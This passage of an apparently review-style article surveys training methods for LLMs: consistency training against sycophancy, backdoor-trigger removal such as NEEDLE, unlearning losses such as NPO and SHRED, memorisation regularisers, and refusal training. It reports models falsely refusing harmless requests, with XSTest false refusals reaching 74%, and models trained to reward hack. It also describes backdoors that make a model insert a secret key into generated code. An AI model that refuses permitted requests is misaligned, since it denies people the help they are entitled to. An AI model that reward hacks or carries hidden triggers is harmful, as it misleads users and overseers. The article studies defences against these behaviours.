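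Training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues trained only on the matching suffix, the longest stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share. In the example, the suffix is the whole question and excludes the user's remark. This makes the method weaker against cues at the end of a prompt, because the shared suffix may then be only an end marker. Irpan and colleagues set the weight of the activation loss to 10⁻⁴ because even small gradients from it could change the model's behaviour a lot. The two weights are on different scales, so 10⁻⁴ doesn't mean ten thousand times less suppression.

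Trained this way, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 86% with patching, and its accuracy on plain MMLU questions fell from 61.0% to 58.6%. In the results below for the four larger models, each cell gives the rate of choosing the user's wrong suggestion, then accuracy on plain MMLU questions.

| Model | Before training | GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers | Own answers | Own activations |
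|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% / 65.9% | 36.0% / 65.3% | 26.0% / 66.0% | 26.7% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% / 76.9% | 29.7% / 77.3% | 20.0% / 78.7% | 17.6% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% / 81.4% | 27.0% / 79.7% | 20.5% / 82.3% | 19.9% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% / 90.3% | 18.6% / 66.4% | 10.8% / 89.1% | 13.3% / 87.8% |

In the three Gemma models, both forms of consistency training cut sycophancy by about a third without lowering accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sycophantic to begin with, and the activation-level version lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points while reducing sycophancy by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

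Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers hurt Gemini far more, lowering its accuracy by 24 points and making it more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues call this capability staleness, in which a strong model learns to imitate an older and weaker one. Training on the model's own answers avoids this because they match its current ability. Old answers can also reflect guidelines that the developer has since changed.

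Imitating a weaker model cannot fully explain the loss, though, because Gemma 2 2B lost eight points after training on the same answers, and GPT-3.5 was if anything the better model, with about 70% on MMLU in OpenAI's own tests. Unnecessary movement, as in the experiments on forgetting, fits that case better. Old answers don't always reduce accuracy, either. Gemma 2 27B kept its accuracy, but its sycophancy did not change, so the training run that Irpan and colleagues selected may have changed the model very little. In their experiments on jailbreaks, which are wrappers designed to get a model to answer harmful requests, the old answers came from a model only one generation back, and accuracy ended 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh answers.

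### Which part of the model to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods with two new ones. One matches attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions, and the other matches the values inside the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The table averages the results over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The gap is how much more often a model picks an answer when the user suggests it.

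| What training matches | Gap on held-out questions | Sycophancy on an Anthropic test (50% = none) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 28.9 points | 90.3% | 68.2% |
| Output | 23.6 points | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Activations after each layer | 1.1 points | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| Attention weights | 0.5 points | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Feed-forward values | 5.9 points | 83.8% | 67.9% |

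No model lost more than 1.5 points of MMLU accuracy with any method. The three internal methods almost closed the gap, but all four methods left most of the sycophancy on the Anthropic test. A model can apparently learn to ignore one kind of suggestion without getting much better at ignoring other kinds, so a developer should train on varied cues and reserve some kinds for testing.

The weak result for output-level training conflicts with Irpan and colleagues' finding that the two original methods work about equally well. The results differ even for the same model, Gemma 3 4B. Irpan and colleagues reduced its rate of following wrong suggestions on MMLU from 38% to 26%, whereas Gautam and colleagues measured a gap of 52 points both before and after training. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and trained the attention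 weights directly, while Gautam and colleagues trained a small add-on to them. Until the conflict is resolved, it would be a mistake to reject the output-level method because of one poor run.

Output-level training is clearly the better choice for some behaviours. When a user repeatedly rejects its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to produce text that resembles distress. Output-level training reduced this almost to zero, while all three internal methods made it worse. The behaviour develops over many responses, so matching activations on a shared part of the prompt misses most of it. Output-level training also did better against jailbreaks in Irpan and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it lowered the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%, while the activation-level version lowered it only to 52.2%. However, the output-level version also led to many more refusals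 of harmless requests.

Gautam and colleagues also found damage that MMLU does not measure. After the training against distress, the jailbreak success rate on Gemma 3 27B rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone demanding dangerous instructions.

### When consistency makes a behaviour worse

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested it on models for which this assumption may not hold. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including both methods from Irpan and colleagues. Some models had learned reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that contains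 the expected test results. Others had learned to confirm users' wrong arithmetic.

| Method | Change in reward hacking | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-level | −55.2 points | +18.8 points |
| Output-level | −48.5 points | +10.0 points |

Each figure is an average over 20 training runs. Activation-level training increased sycophancy in 18 of the 20 runs, which is unlikely to be chance. Output-level training increased it in about two thirds of runs, which could be chance. The five other methods also raised sycophancy more often than they lowered it. These methods fine-tune a model on answers it generated and, in most cases, also scored, filtered or revised.

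Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does consistently. Reward hacking in their models was brittle. One response guessed at the test cases, another repeated a question to inflate a count, and small changes to the prompt could produce a different behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation. Training a model to agree with itself would therefore tend to weaken reward hacking and reinforce sycophancy.

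As evidence, Africa and Mani compared the training answers from 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. The KL divergence between the two was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This is suggestive but indirect, because it measures disagreement between two models rather than how much one model's behaviour changes with the prompt. They also trained models on their own single most likely answers, without any scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, while sycophancy barely changed. So at least part of the reduction in reward hacking seems to come from further training on self-generated text, regardless of its consistency. Africa and Mani acknowledge that a complete causal account is missing.

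Africa and Mani's results conflict less with those of Irpan and colleagues than they appear to, because the two groups started from different models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already systematically sycophantic, so their recorded answers often were too. It is unclear how this happens when the clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no claim to agree with, though a model with a fixed habit of praise might offer it anyway. When Africa and Mani started the whole procedure from Llama models that already had assistant training, average sycophancy barely changed (−0.2 points), whereas it rose by 19.8 points when they started from the base versions.

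Developers can fix the problem by reading the recorded answers before training on them. Irpan and colleagues did a version of this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt.

### Removing backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen response. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A good removal method brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. This is possible in principle when the trigger is meaningless.

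Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use a form of output-level consistency training. Their models fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. To find the trigger, the method hides each word of a suspicious prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the answer but that the surrounding text does little to predict. It then keeps a frozen copy of the compromised model as a teacher and trains another copy, the student, on

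KL(teacher without trigger‖student with trigger) + β × KL(teacher without trigger‖student without trigger)

The first term suppresses the backdoor, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. With β at 1, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Wang and colleagues measured clean performance by having another model rate answers from 1 to 5, and the average rating went from 3.57 to 3.56. Some individual models changed more, with one dropping from 3.76 to 3.38 and another rising from 3.88 to 4.14.

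In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edit the model's weights without any training. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the developer to know the trigger. It averages the model's activations over responses to prompts with the trigger, subtracts the average for prompts without it, and treats the difference as the backdoor's direction. It changes the weights in the middle and later layers so that they can no longer add anything along that direction. The table shows averages over six attacks, and clean performance is the relative change in benchmark scores.

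| Method | Gemma 3 4B: attack success | Gemma 3 4B: clean performance | Qwen3 4B: attack success | Qwen3 4B: clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| Penalty on differences between successive layers | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |

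The layer penalty does not use the trigger, and on Gemma it removed most of the backdoor only with a large loss of task accuracy. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted looks mediocre on average, but it reduced attack success to 1% or less on four of the six attacks and left it between 84% and 92% on the other two. Those two attacks make the model insert a secret key when it is asked for computer code, whereas the fine-tuning prompts were general instructions. NEEDLE had coding prompts for those two attacks, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to fine-tuning. The results do suggest that training inputs should include the kind of task on which the trigger works.

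NEEDLE also involves trade-offs. On one Gemma attack, the standard edit to layers 12 to 34 left attack success at 3% and reduced clean performance by 0.2%. Editing all 34 layers reduced attack success to zero but reduced clean performance by about 4%. The backdoor's direction also overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor's direction without precautions increased harmful responses by 14.0 points, so Kim and colleagues held four refusal directions fixed, which limited the increase to 5.8 points. This protection makes some backdoors harder to remove. When the attacker's chosen response was itself a refusal, attack success on Qwen remained as high as 15.5%.

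Developers sometimes create triggers themselves. When they have to fine-tune on data with a harmful trait, they can add an instruction that describes the trait, so that the model shows it only when the instruction is present. Gautam and colleagues found that restoring such an instruction brought back misaligned responses 29 to 40% of the time. One pass of output-level consistency training reduced that rate almost to zero, and it also worked on paraphrases of the instruction. The same amount of further training on ordinary instructions helped only partly, so additional training alone does not explain the full reduction.

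### When to use these methods

These methods are the right choice when someone can add or delete the cue without changing the correct response. Trigger phrases and irrelevant backgrounds meet this condition easily. A user's disagreement meets it only when the user gives no new reason, so the training data should also include real corrections, as in Ma and colleagues' joint training.

An input-gradient penalty requires correct task labels and, for some examples, a mask showing which inputs are irrelevant. It is best suited to images or tables of numbers where the cue cannot simply be removed. When the cue can be removed, training on inputs without it is easier and, in Dembinsky and colleagues' results, more effective.

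Consistency training doesn't require correct answers, only clean prompts and a way to add the cue to them. It can work with little data. Gautam and colleagues used at most 200 pairs to remove the learned instruction and 4,000 prompts to reduce sycophancy, and Wang and colleagues used 512 prompts. The activation-level version also requires access to the model's internals and a long stretch of text shared by the clean prompt and the version with the cue. For a backdoor, the developer must first find the trigger, because training on the pairs can't teach a model to ignore an unknown trigger.

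## Training a model to stop producing particular content

To stop a model from reciting a novel or revealing a private fact, a developer has to target the content itself, because many different prompts can elicit it and training the model to ignore one cue is not enough. Machine unlearning targets content the model has already learned, while memorisation regularisers try to stop the model from storing it.

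### Losses on the forget set

Most unlearning methods fit a formula that *LEAF-OPD* (2026) gives in its general form:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss uses the forget set, and the retain loss uses a sample of what the model should keep. Here λ multiplies the retain loss, so a larger λ means less suppression.

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

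gradient ascent loss = average of ln p(answer) over the forget set

One way to train a model to stop giving the answers in a forget set is to minimise ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. This loss has no lower limit, so it can keep falling after the model has almost stopped giving the answer. Reducing p from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 4.5, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6. The gradient on the answer's score also grows as p falls. A network gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores to probabilities, and the derivative of ln p with respect to the answer's score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.9999 when p is 0.0001.

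Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, watched this happen. Under gradient ascent alone, their model's performance on other tasks soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Their alternative adapts direct preference optimisation by dropping the preferred response and keeping only the response to avoid:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

where r is the new model's probability for the whole answer divided by the original model's. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Take an answer of twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) and the common setting β = 0.1. Once each token is about three times less likely than before, the multiplier is 0.18, and once each is ten times less likely, it is 0.02. As β approaches zero, the method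 turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that negative preference optimisation moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly, which is not the same as never getting there.

Other methods change the model's activations on forget-set text. The best known, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), trains a layer so that its activations on that text point in a random direction. In its simplest form, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activations and a fixed random vector. Its gradient shrinks as the activations approach the vector, so the loss can't grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent. LUNAR, a related method, moves the activations towards a region where the model responds that it cannot answer.

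### Retain terms

Developers usually add one of two retain losses. The first is the ordinary training loss on retain data, the average of −ln p(correct answer). Combining it with gradient ascent is called gradient difference. Minimising this loss makes the answers in the retain data more likely, including ones the model already gave, so it can shift the model towards the style and subject of that data.

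The second is KL(original model‖new model), averaged over retain inputs. Its value and gradient both start at zero, so it has no effect until the new model drifts from the original. It then pulls the whole output distribution back towards the original.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) compared these combinations on Llama-2-7B, using the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan wiki about them as the retain set. The scores measure overlap with the true text, multiplied by 100.

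| Method | Reciting the novels | Answering questions about the novels | Answering retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + ordinary retain loss | 0.0 | 36.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.0 | 34.6 | 62.1 |
| NPO | 13.0 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| NPO + ordinary retain loss | 54.6 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| NPO + KL | 51.4 | 31.2 | 60.3 |

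Without a retain term, gradient ascent made the model unusable, and NPO nearly did. Gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss stopped the recitation with almost no loss of accuracy, but the model could still answer most of the questions about the novels that it could answer before. That might satisfy a copyright holder, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the model to forget the facts. The retain set probably helped preserve those facts, since its fan wiki text repeats many of them.

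The same comparison on BBC news articles gave a different ranking. With the ordinary retain loss, gradient ascent lowered the recitation score only from 56.9 to 52.2, while NPO lowered it to 26.9. Abitante and colleagues searched retain weights from 0.1 to 300, so each row shows the result for one weight in that range, and choosing another could change the ranking.

The choice of retain term also complicates a recent study of agents, which are models that can use tools and stored notes. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about ten of the authors. The table gives word overlap with the reference answers (token-level F1, from 0 to 100) for the models without tools or notes.

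| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: forget set | Llama-3.1-8B: retain set | Qwen3-8B: forget set | Qwen3-8B: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |

On Llama, NPO lowered the forget-set score by 22.9 percentage points and the retain-set score by 15.8, while gradient difference lowered them by 6.3 and 1.5. These drops are mislabelled as percentages in the paper's text. Relative to the starting scores, NPO lowered the forget-set score by 46% and the retain-set score by 31%, and gradient difference lowered them by 13% and 3%.

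This comparison is a poor test of NPO as a forget loss, because NPO ran for ten passes through the forget set without a retain term, while gradient difference ran for five passes with a retain term. The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same learning rate and number of passes on both models, gradient ascent with KL hardly changed Llama but damaged Qwen more than either of the other methods did.

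The target for the forget-set score should be above zero, because a plausible guess shares words with the true answer. When asked how an author's early life shaped their writing, Qwen after NPO invented a childhood split between city and countryside. This answer scored 22.5, although the reference answer is about a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. NPO's score of 27.0 on Llama may therefore be closer to complete forgetting than it looks.

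Some of the damage from unlearning is reversible. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) first edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They then trained the edited model to bring its outputs on unrelated text closer to the original model's, accepting only updates that preserved the forgetting. Accuracy on the hazardous questions, where guessing gives 25%, was about 29% after each stage. MMLU accuracy was 68.4% before unlearning, 57.9% after the first stage and 63.8% after the second. More than half of the MMLU accuracy lost in the first stage was therefore unnecessary for the forgetting. Without the forgetting requirement, the second stage raised MMLU accuracy by only one more point, and accuracy on the hazardous questions went back up to 44.6%.

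### The boundary between forgetting and retaining

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. There may be only a few dozen facts to remove, but the model has to forget each one however a user asks for it. It also has to keep every other fact it knows, including facts about the same shuttle's earlier flights, and nobody can list them all. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call this an asymmetric generalisation problem. Forgetting has to generalise from a few examples to all wordings of a few facts, while retention has to generalise from a limited retain set to everything else the model knows.

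Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and three kinds of question test each fact:

- A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
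- An indirect question leaves out the name, for instance by asking about "the disaster of January 1986".

Every question comes in fifteen variants, including fill-in-the-blank versions. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants, so that a model can't pass by learning one style. Indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions about it gets the model to reveal it.

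The retain questions test several ways in which forgetting can spread. Some are sorted into sixteen tiers by their distance from the topic, from Challenger's first flight to unrelated accidents, with the five most distant tiers held back for testing. Others copy the form of a forget question ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?") or reuse one of its words, as in a question about the ocean trench Challenger Deep. The rest cover general knowledge. Retention is the average score over all of these.

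Peleg and colleagues applied the same methods to Llama-3.2-3B on the Challenger topic twice, once with narrow training data and once with broad, to see how much the data mattered. The narrow data had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics, as in an earlier benchmark. The broad data came from SUITE. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of the 25 facts that at least one question could still elicit, and the second is accuracy on the retain questions.

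| Method | Narrow training data | Broad training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 51.1% | 100% / 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% / 23.8% | 4% / 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% / 40.8% | 12% / 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% / 46.9% | 100% / 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% / 47.1% | 0% / 50.5% |

Broad data nearly eliminated the loss of retention from gradient difference, which had been severe and had seemed inherent to the method. NPO had almost completely failed to make the model forget with narrow data, but became fairly good at it with broad data, although its retention fell by a point. With narrow data, NPO had seemed to work when tested only with direct questions, because these elicited only 16% of the facts.

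RMU did not benefit in the same way, since even after the broad training the model revealed 8% of the facts when asked directly and 96% when asked in reverse. After the narrow training, any capitalised "Challenger" had disrupted its answers, whatever the question was about, while lowercase "challenger" had no effect. Disruption tied to a name offers little protection when a user leaves the name out.

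Peleg and colleagues developed JensUn++ and tuned the settings for all the methods on this topic and model, so its lead may be smaller on other topics or models. JensUn++ trains the model to give a fixed refusal on forget questions and to match its original output distribution on retain questions. Gradient difference and NPO specify only what the model should not say, and it often responds with nonsense. After unlearning all four topics in turn, Llama gave gibberish on 84% of forget questions with gradient difference, 25% with NPO and none with JensUn++.

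General benchmarks miss most of the damage to knowledge close to the removed subject. In that four-topic test, gradient difference reduced MMLU accuracy only from 58.0% to 57.2%, but accuracy on the nearest tier of retain questions fell from 44.0% to 17.3%. Even the best method, JensUn++, fell to 38.7% on that tier. *RA²* (2026) similarly reports that models trained to remove hazardous knowledge can keep their MMLU scores but fail a harmless task when its prompt mentions something close to the removed subject. A developer should therefore write the nearest retain questions first and put some in the training data and others in the test.

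### Unlearning without a retain set

Good retain data are hard to assemble, and some methods try to do without them. Gradient ascent alone needs none, with the results described above. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies text to retain within the forget set. In the sentence "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", the date is private information about an invented author, but "was born on" is ordinary English that the model should keep.

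SHRED uses token probabilities to choose which parts of a text to forget. It runs the original model on each forget-set text and selects the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities, which tends to contain names, dates and other specifics. At those positions, it sets the probability of the memorised token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the memorised token is "1951", with a probability of 0.6, and "1950" has a probability of 0.1, the target for "1950" is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. At all other positions, the target is the original distribution. Training minimises the KL divergence from the targets to the new model. Because the targets are fixed, the loss has a minimum, and Hu and colleagues found that performance stayed nearly constant over tens of thousands of extra training steps.

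The share of tokens marked for forgetting determines how strongly the content is suppressed. The model forgot little when this share was 10%. At 100%, no tokens in the text were left to preserve the model's existing behaviour, and the trade-off between suppression and task accuracy was worse than at 50 to 75%.

On the Harry Potter test, SHRED removed slightly more knowledge of the novels than NPO with a retain set (the score fell from 0.59 to 0.24, against 0.25 for NPO) and kept more of the retain-set knowledge (the score fell from 0.67 to 0.52, against 0.45). But the claim that SHRED preserves a model's usefulness is too strong. On news articles, it cut the recitation score from 0.58 to 0.20, almost exactly the score of a model retrained without the targeted articles, but it also cut knowledge of the articles to be kept from 0.55 to 0.39, while the retrained model lost almost none.

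With SHRED, the overall usefulness score on TOFU rose from 0.63 to 0.66, but knowledge of the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The overall score rose because it is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its smallest components. Knowledge of real authors rose from 0.07 to 0.25 and knowledge of world facts from 0.02 to 0.11, which outweighed the loss on the material that a retain set would have protected. A competing method that trained on the retained authors kept its score of 0.99 on them. SHRED makes most sense when no suitable retain data exist for training, though the developer still needs some for testing. It also can't remove a whole field of knowledge from a few documents, because it acts only on facts that the forget set contains.

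### Reducing verbatim memorisation during training

Preventing memorisation would make some unlearning unnecessary. The usual test for memorisation is whether the model's most likely continuation from the start of a training text exactly matches the original. Two studies using this test reached apparently opposite conclusions about regularisers.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on number sequences or Wikipedia text. They altered a few training examples at random and counted how many of the altered versions the model reproduced. They then compared three regularisers with methods that remove memorised text afterwards:

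- Spectral norm regularisation discourages weights that amplify small changes in the input.
- Loss truncation skips the examples that the model predicts worst.
- Example-tied dropout reserves some weights for each example and deletes them after training.

The best removal method, BalancedSubnet, searches for weights that the model needs to reproduce the memorised text but not to predict other text, and deletes them. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

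| Method | Number sequences: memorised | Number sequences: accuracy | Wikipedia: memorised | Wikipedia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 97.0% | 13.1% | 56.9 |
| Spectral norm | 0.1% | 96.8% | 16.5% | 57.6 |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 12.9% | 57.3 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0.0% | 41.6% | 0.0% | infinite |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 57.2 |

Spectral norm regularisation worked on the number sequences but took about four hours, compared with six seconds for BalancedSubnet. On Wikipedia text, no regulariser both reduced memorisation and left a usable model. Sakarvadia and colleagues concluded that regularisers are slow and ineffective. But when the altered examples were backdoors in Wikipedia text, two regularisers cut memorisation from 100% to about 15% without raising perplexity. The spectral norm figures for that test almost duplicate those in the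 table, however, so they may be a mistake. The comparison also favours removal because BalancedSubnet has to be given the memorised sequences and a regulariser does not.

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned existing models with up to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 ordinary examples. Their regulariser looks at n-grams, short runs of consecutive tokens, and adds this to the task loss:

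λ × Σ [max(0, p_new(g) − p_original(g) − τ)]²

The sum runs over n-grams g. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning raises an n-gram's probability by more than the tolerated margin τ. With τ at 0.1, an n-gram whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7 adds 0.16λ, and one that stays at 0.7 adds nothing.

| Method (average over six models) | Memorised | Loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4% | – |
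| Stopping early when n-gram overlap gets high | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| Goldfish loss, which leaves random tokens out of the loss | 6.1% | 5.2 points |
| N-gram regulariser | 5.4% | 5.0 points |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 40%" is relative to early stopping and matches the largest differences for single models and tasks. The average reduction relative to early stopping is 34%. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the average reduction is about 70%, but task performance is five points lower.

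One study trained tiny models from scratch and planted corrupted examples, while the other fine-tuned large models on normal text. Unlike training from scratch, fine-tuning starts with a model that has not seen the data, and the n-gram penalty uses that model as a reference. The regularisers that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested have no such reference. This can't fully explain the studies' different results, because the Goldfish loss has no reference model either and did nearly as well as the n-gram penalty.

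A third study supports the idea that the target of the penalty matters. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned models on student essays and medical cases containing personal details. They split the data in half, trained a reference model on one half, and trained the model they wanted on the other half with the loss

−ln p(token) + w × max(0, ln p(token) − ln p_ref(token) − τ)

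averaged over tokens. Both halves teach a model how to write an address, but only one contains a particular student's address. When the new model gets ahead of the reference by more than τ, the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by 1 − w. With w at 0.5 the model learns the token half as fast, with w at 1 it stops learning it, and with w above 1 it starts to unlearn it.

TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of task performance. Generic regularisers barely changed memorisation even during fine-tuning, so the difference between fine-tuning and training from scratch doesn't fully explain why they fail. Differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise to mask it, lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

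The choice of reference may also explain part of the five-point drop in accuracy with the n-gram regulariser. A model not trained on medical records gives low probability to phrases that any competent medical model should predict, so a penalty relative to that model discourages useful learning along with memorisation. TRAP's reference has already learned those phrases, but as a result the final model trains on only half of the data, which may be too little for a developer with few records.

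## Training a model to refuse, and the false refusals that follow

Refusal training aims to make a model reliably decline harmful requests, such as how to build a weapon, which is a more modest goal than making it forget the answers. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The most common side effect is the false refusal, in which the model refuses a request it should have answered.

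*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a standard version of refusal training with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the refusals. The share of refusals in the training mixture plays the role of λ. After training, Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 95% of harmful prompts and Llama-3-8B to 93%. But Qwen also refused 34% of the prompts in XSTest, and Llama refused 21%, where XSTest is a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

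### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

All prompts pass through the same weights, so a training step on one prompt also changes the model's responses to others. Suppose the model trains on prompt x. For a small step, the scores it gives to possible next words after another prompt, x′, change by approximately

change in scores for x′ = −η × K(x′, x) × G(x)

where η is the step size and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for x. K multiplies together the gradients of the two prompts' scores with respect to the weights, so it is large when both sets of scores depend on the weights in similar ways.

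Suppose a model has a 5% chance of refusing each of three requests: how to kill a person, how to kill a Python process, and how hurricanes form. Training on the first request raises its log odds of refusal by 5. If K is 0.8 times as large for the Python request as for the first, and 0.2 times as large for the hurricane request, their log odds rise by 4 and 1. The chances of refusal are then 89%, 74% and 13%. Ordinary training examples push the hurricane figure back down, but few of them resemble the Python request, so they lower its figure less.

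Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between harmful prompts and lookalikes and stayed high throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate them. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of a stock refusal reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The model still answered such requests, so counting refusals would have missed this early sign. The estimates of K cover only the first token of each response, but the opening words largely determine whether a response is a refusal.

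### Refusing part of a topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They started with about 40,000 manipulative prompts. The model wrote its own refusals when instructed to, and a separate classifier checked them. The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Discarding these prompts might have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried with stronger instructions, which left 0.2% without an acceptable one.

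They then trained on the refusals alone. After four passes through the data, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of 6,000 held-out manipulative political prompts | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses, averaged over three general safety benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| False refusals on XSTest | 2.00% | 74.00% |

False refusals rose from 5 to 185 out of 250. A second training seed changed XSTest results by up to eight points in related runs, far too little to explain this increase. The training prompts were all political, but the general benchmarks and XSTest cover many other subjects. The model had apparently learned to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous, which would explain both the near-perfect safety score and the false refusals.

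López-Ávila and colleagues next added harmless prompts as a retain set, with a KL penalty. With about 5,000 general prompts answered by another model, false refusals on XSTest were 15.2% in one version of the training and 25.2% in another. With the model's own answers to nearly the same prompts, they were 5.2% and 4.4%, but there were somewhat more unsafe responses. This agrees with the earlier evidence for training on a model's own outputs. However, the researchers checked only the model's own answers to make sure they were not refusals, so the difference in false refusals could be due to either this check or the source of the answers.

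Pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful, had a more local effect. One harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and its harmful partner asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously and deserves condemnation. (Whether to refuse the second request is a policy choice, and many developers would not.) Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut false refusals on new harmless prompts of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. In a separate comparison, similar data left false refusals on XSTest unchanged at 13.2%. A developer therefore needs both general harmless examples and ones close to the forbidden topic.

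The model in that separate comparison, which had also trained on general harmless prompts, gave unsafe responses 18.5% of the time before training on the paired data and 18.2% after, compared with 26.3% for the untrained model. It had lost most of the improvement in general safety along with most of the false refusals, although it had also trained for three times as long.

### Counting both kinds of error

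A refusal rate can rise because a model recognises more harmful requests or because it refuses more of everything. Youden's J distinguishes the two:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

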